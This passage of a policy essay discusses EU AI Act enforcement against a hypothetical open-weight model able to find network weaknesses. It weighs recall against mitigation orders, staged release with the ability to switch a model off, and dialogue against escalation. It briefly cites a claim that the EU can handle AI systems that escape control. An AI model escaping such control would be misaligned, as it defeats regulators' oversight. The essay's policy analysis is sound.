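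All this would make M harder to find and stop law-abiding companies from using it, but it would do little about criminals who already have a copy. It could make things worse for a while, because the people who protect networks would lose a tool that attackers still had. If M can find the weak points in a company's network, it can help the company repair them before an attacker uses them.

The AI Office should therefore hesitate to order the recall of an open model for its hacking skills. Better orders might require the provider to warn the companies most at risk, publish details that help them recognise M's attacks, or pay for tests of poorly defended networks. These count as mitigation, so the Commission would have to evaluate M first, but anyone can evaluate an open model without the provider's help. Recall may be easier to justify for a model whose main danger is help with biological weapons,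 because fewer honest users would need that ability and removing the easy ways to download the model might stop less determined people.

An order works best before the weights are public. The European Commission could use a dialogue about M to seek a binding commitment for the next model, such as offering it only through the provider's own servers for the first three months. Outside researchers would then have time to test it with better tools while the provider could still add a filter or switch it off. The duties for systemic risk apply to open models too, but they are of limited use if the provider takes them seriously only after releasing the weights.

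### Dialogue first, or every power at once

The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues a "first tool of choice" and says that the AI Office may use its formal powers if these dialogues are not enough. The Commission had held such dialogues for a year before the powers began, and planned to intensify them afterwards.

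There are good reasons for this approach. An office with 38 safety staff cannot take every company to court. OpenAI shared its cybersecurity model with the AI Office in May, when nobody could have forced it to. Fines can also provoke a political backlash. After the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under another law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, as Tech Policy Press reports.

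The open letter of November 2026 asks the Commission to go further and use what Uuk's summary calls the "full escalation ladder", up to fines and removal from the market. Its signatories include The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and the researcher Stuart Russell. They also want the EU to be able to check claims, including those about computing power and test results.

A letter to the Commission before the powers took effect made a similar appeal. Its signatories included Russell and Yoshua Bengio, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind an appeal in July, told Tech Policy Press that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident.

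In October, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen said that the EU had sufficient tools to deal with AI systems that escape control, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). She is mostly right about the powers the law provides, but the AI Office has not publicly shown that it can use them, and providers will notice that when deciding how much to disclose.

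The letter is most persuasive about verification. It would be a mistake for the Commission to take every enforcement step against OpenAI or Anthropic merely to show that it can, because it would risk losing its first case on weak evidence. An evaluation, by contrast, does not accuse anyone of a breach, and it might show that a model is safer than its critics believe. It is also a legal condition for ordering mitigation against a provider's will. If the AI Office cannot test M quickly, it will have to either request voluntary mitigation or remove M from the market, and it will usually choose the request.

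Dialogue would work better with a time limit. The AI Office could give M's provider two weeks to repeat the test and propose safeguards, while the Office's staff consulted the Board and prepared an evaluation. The provider would lose nothing by cooperating, and would know that refusing would not stop the Office from finding out M's success rate.
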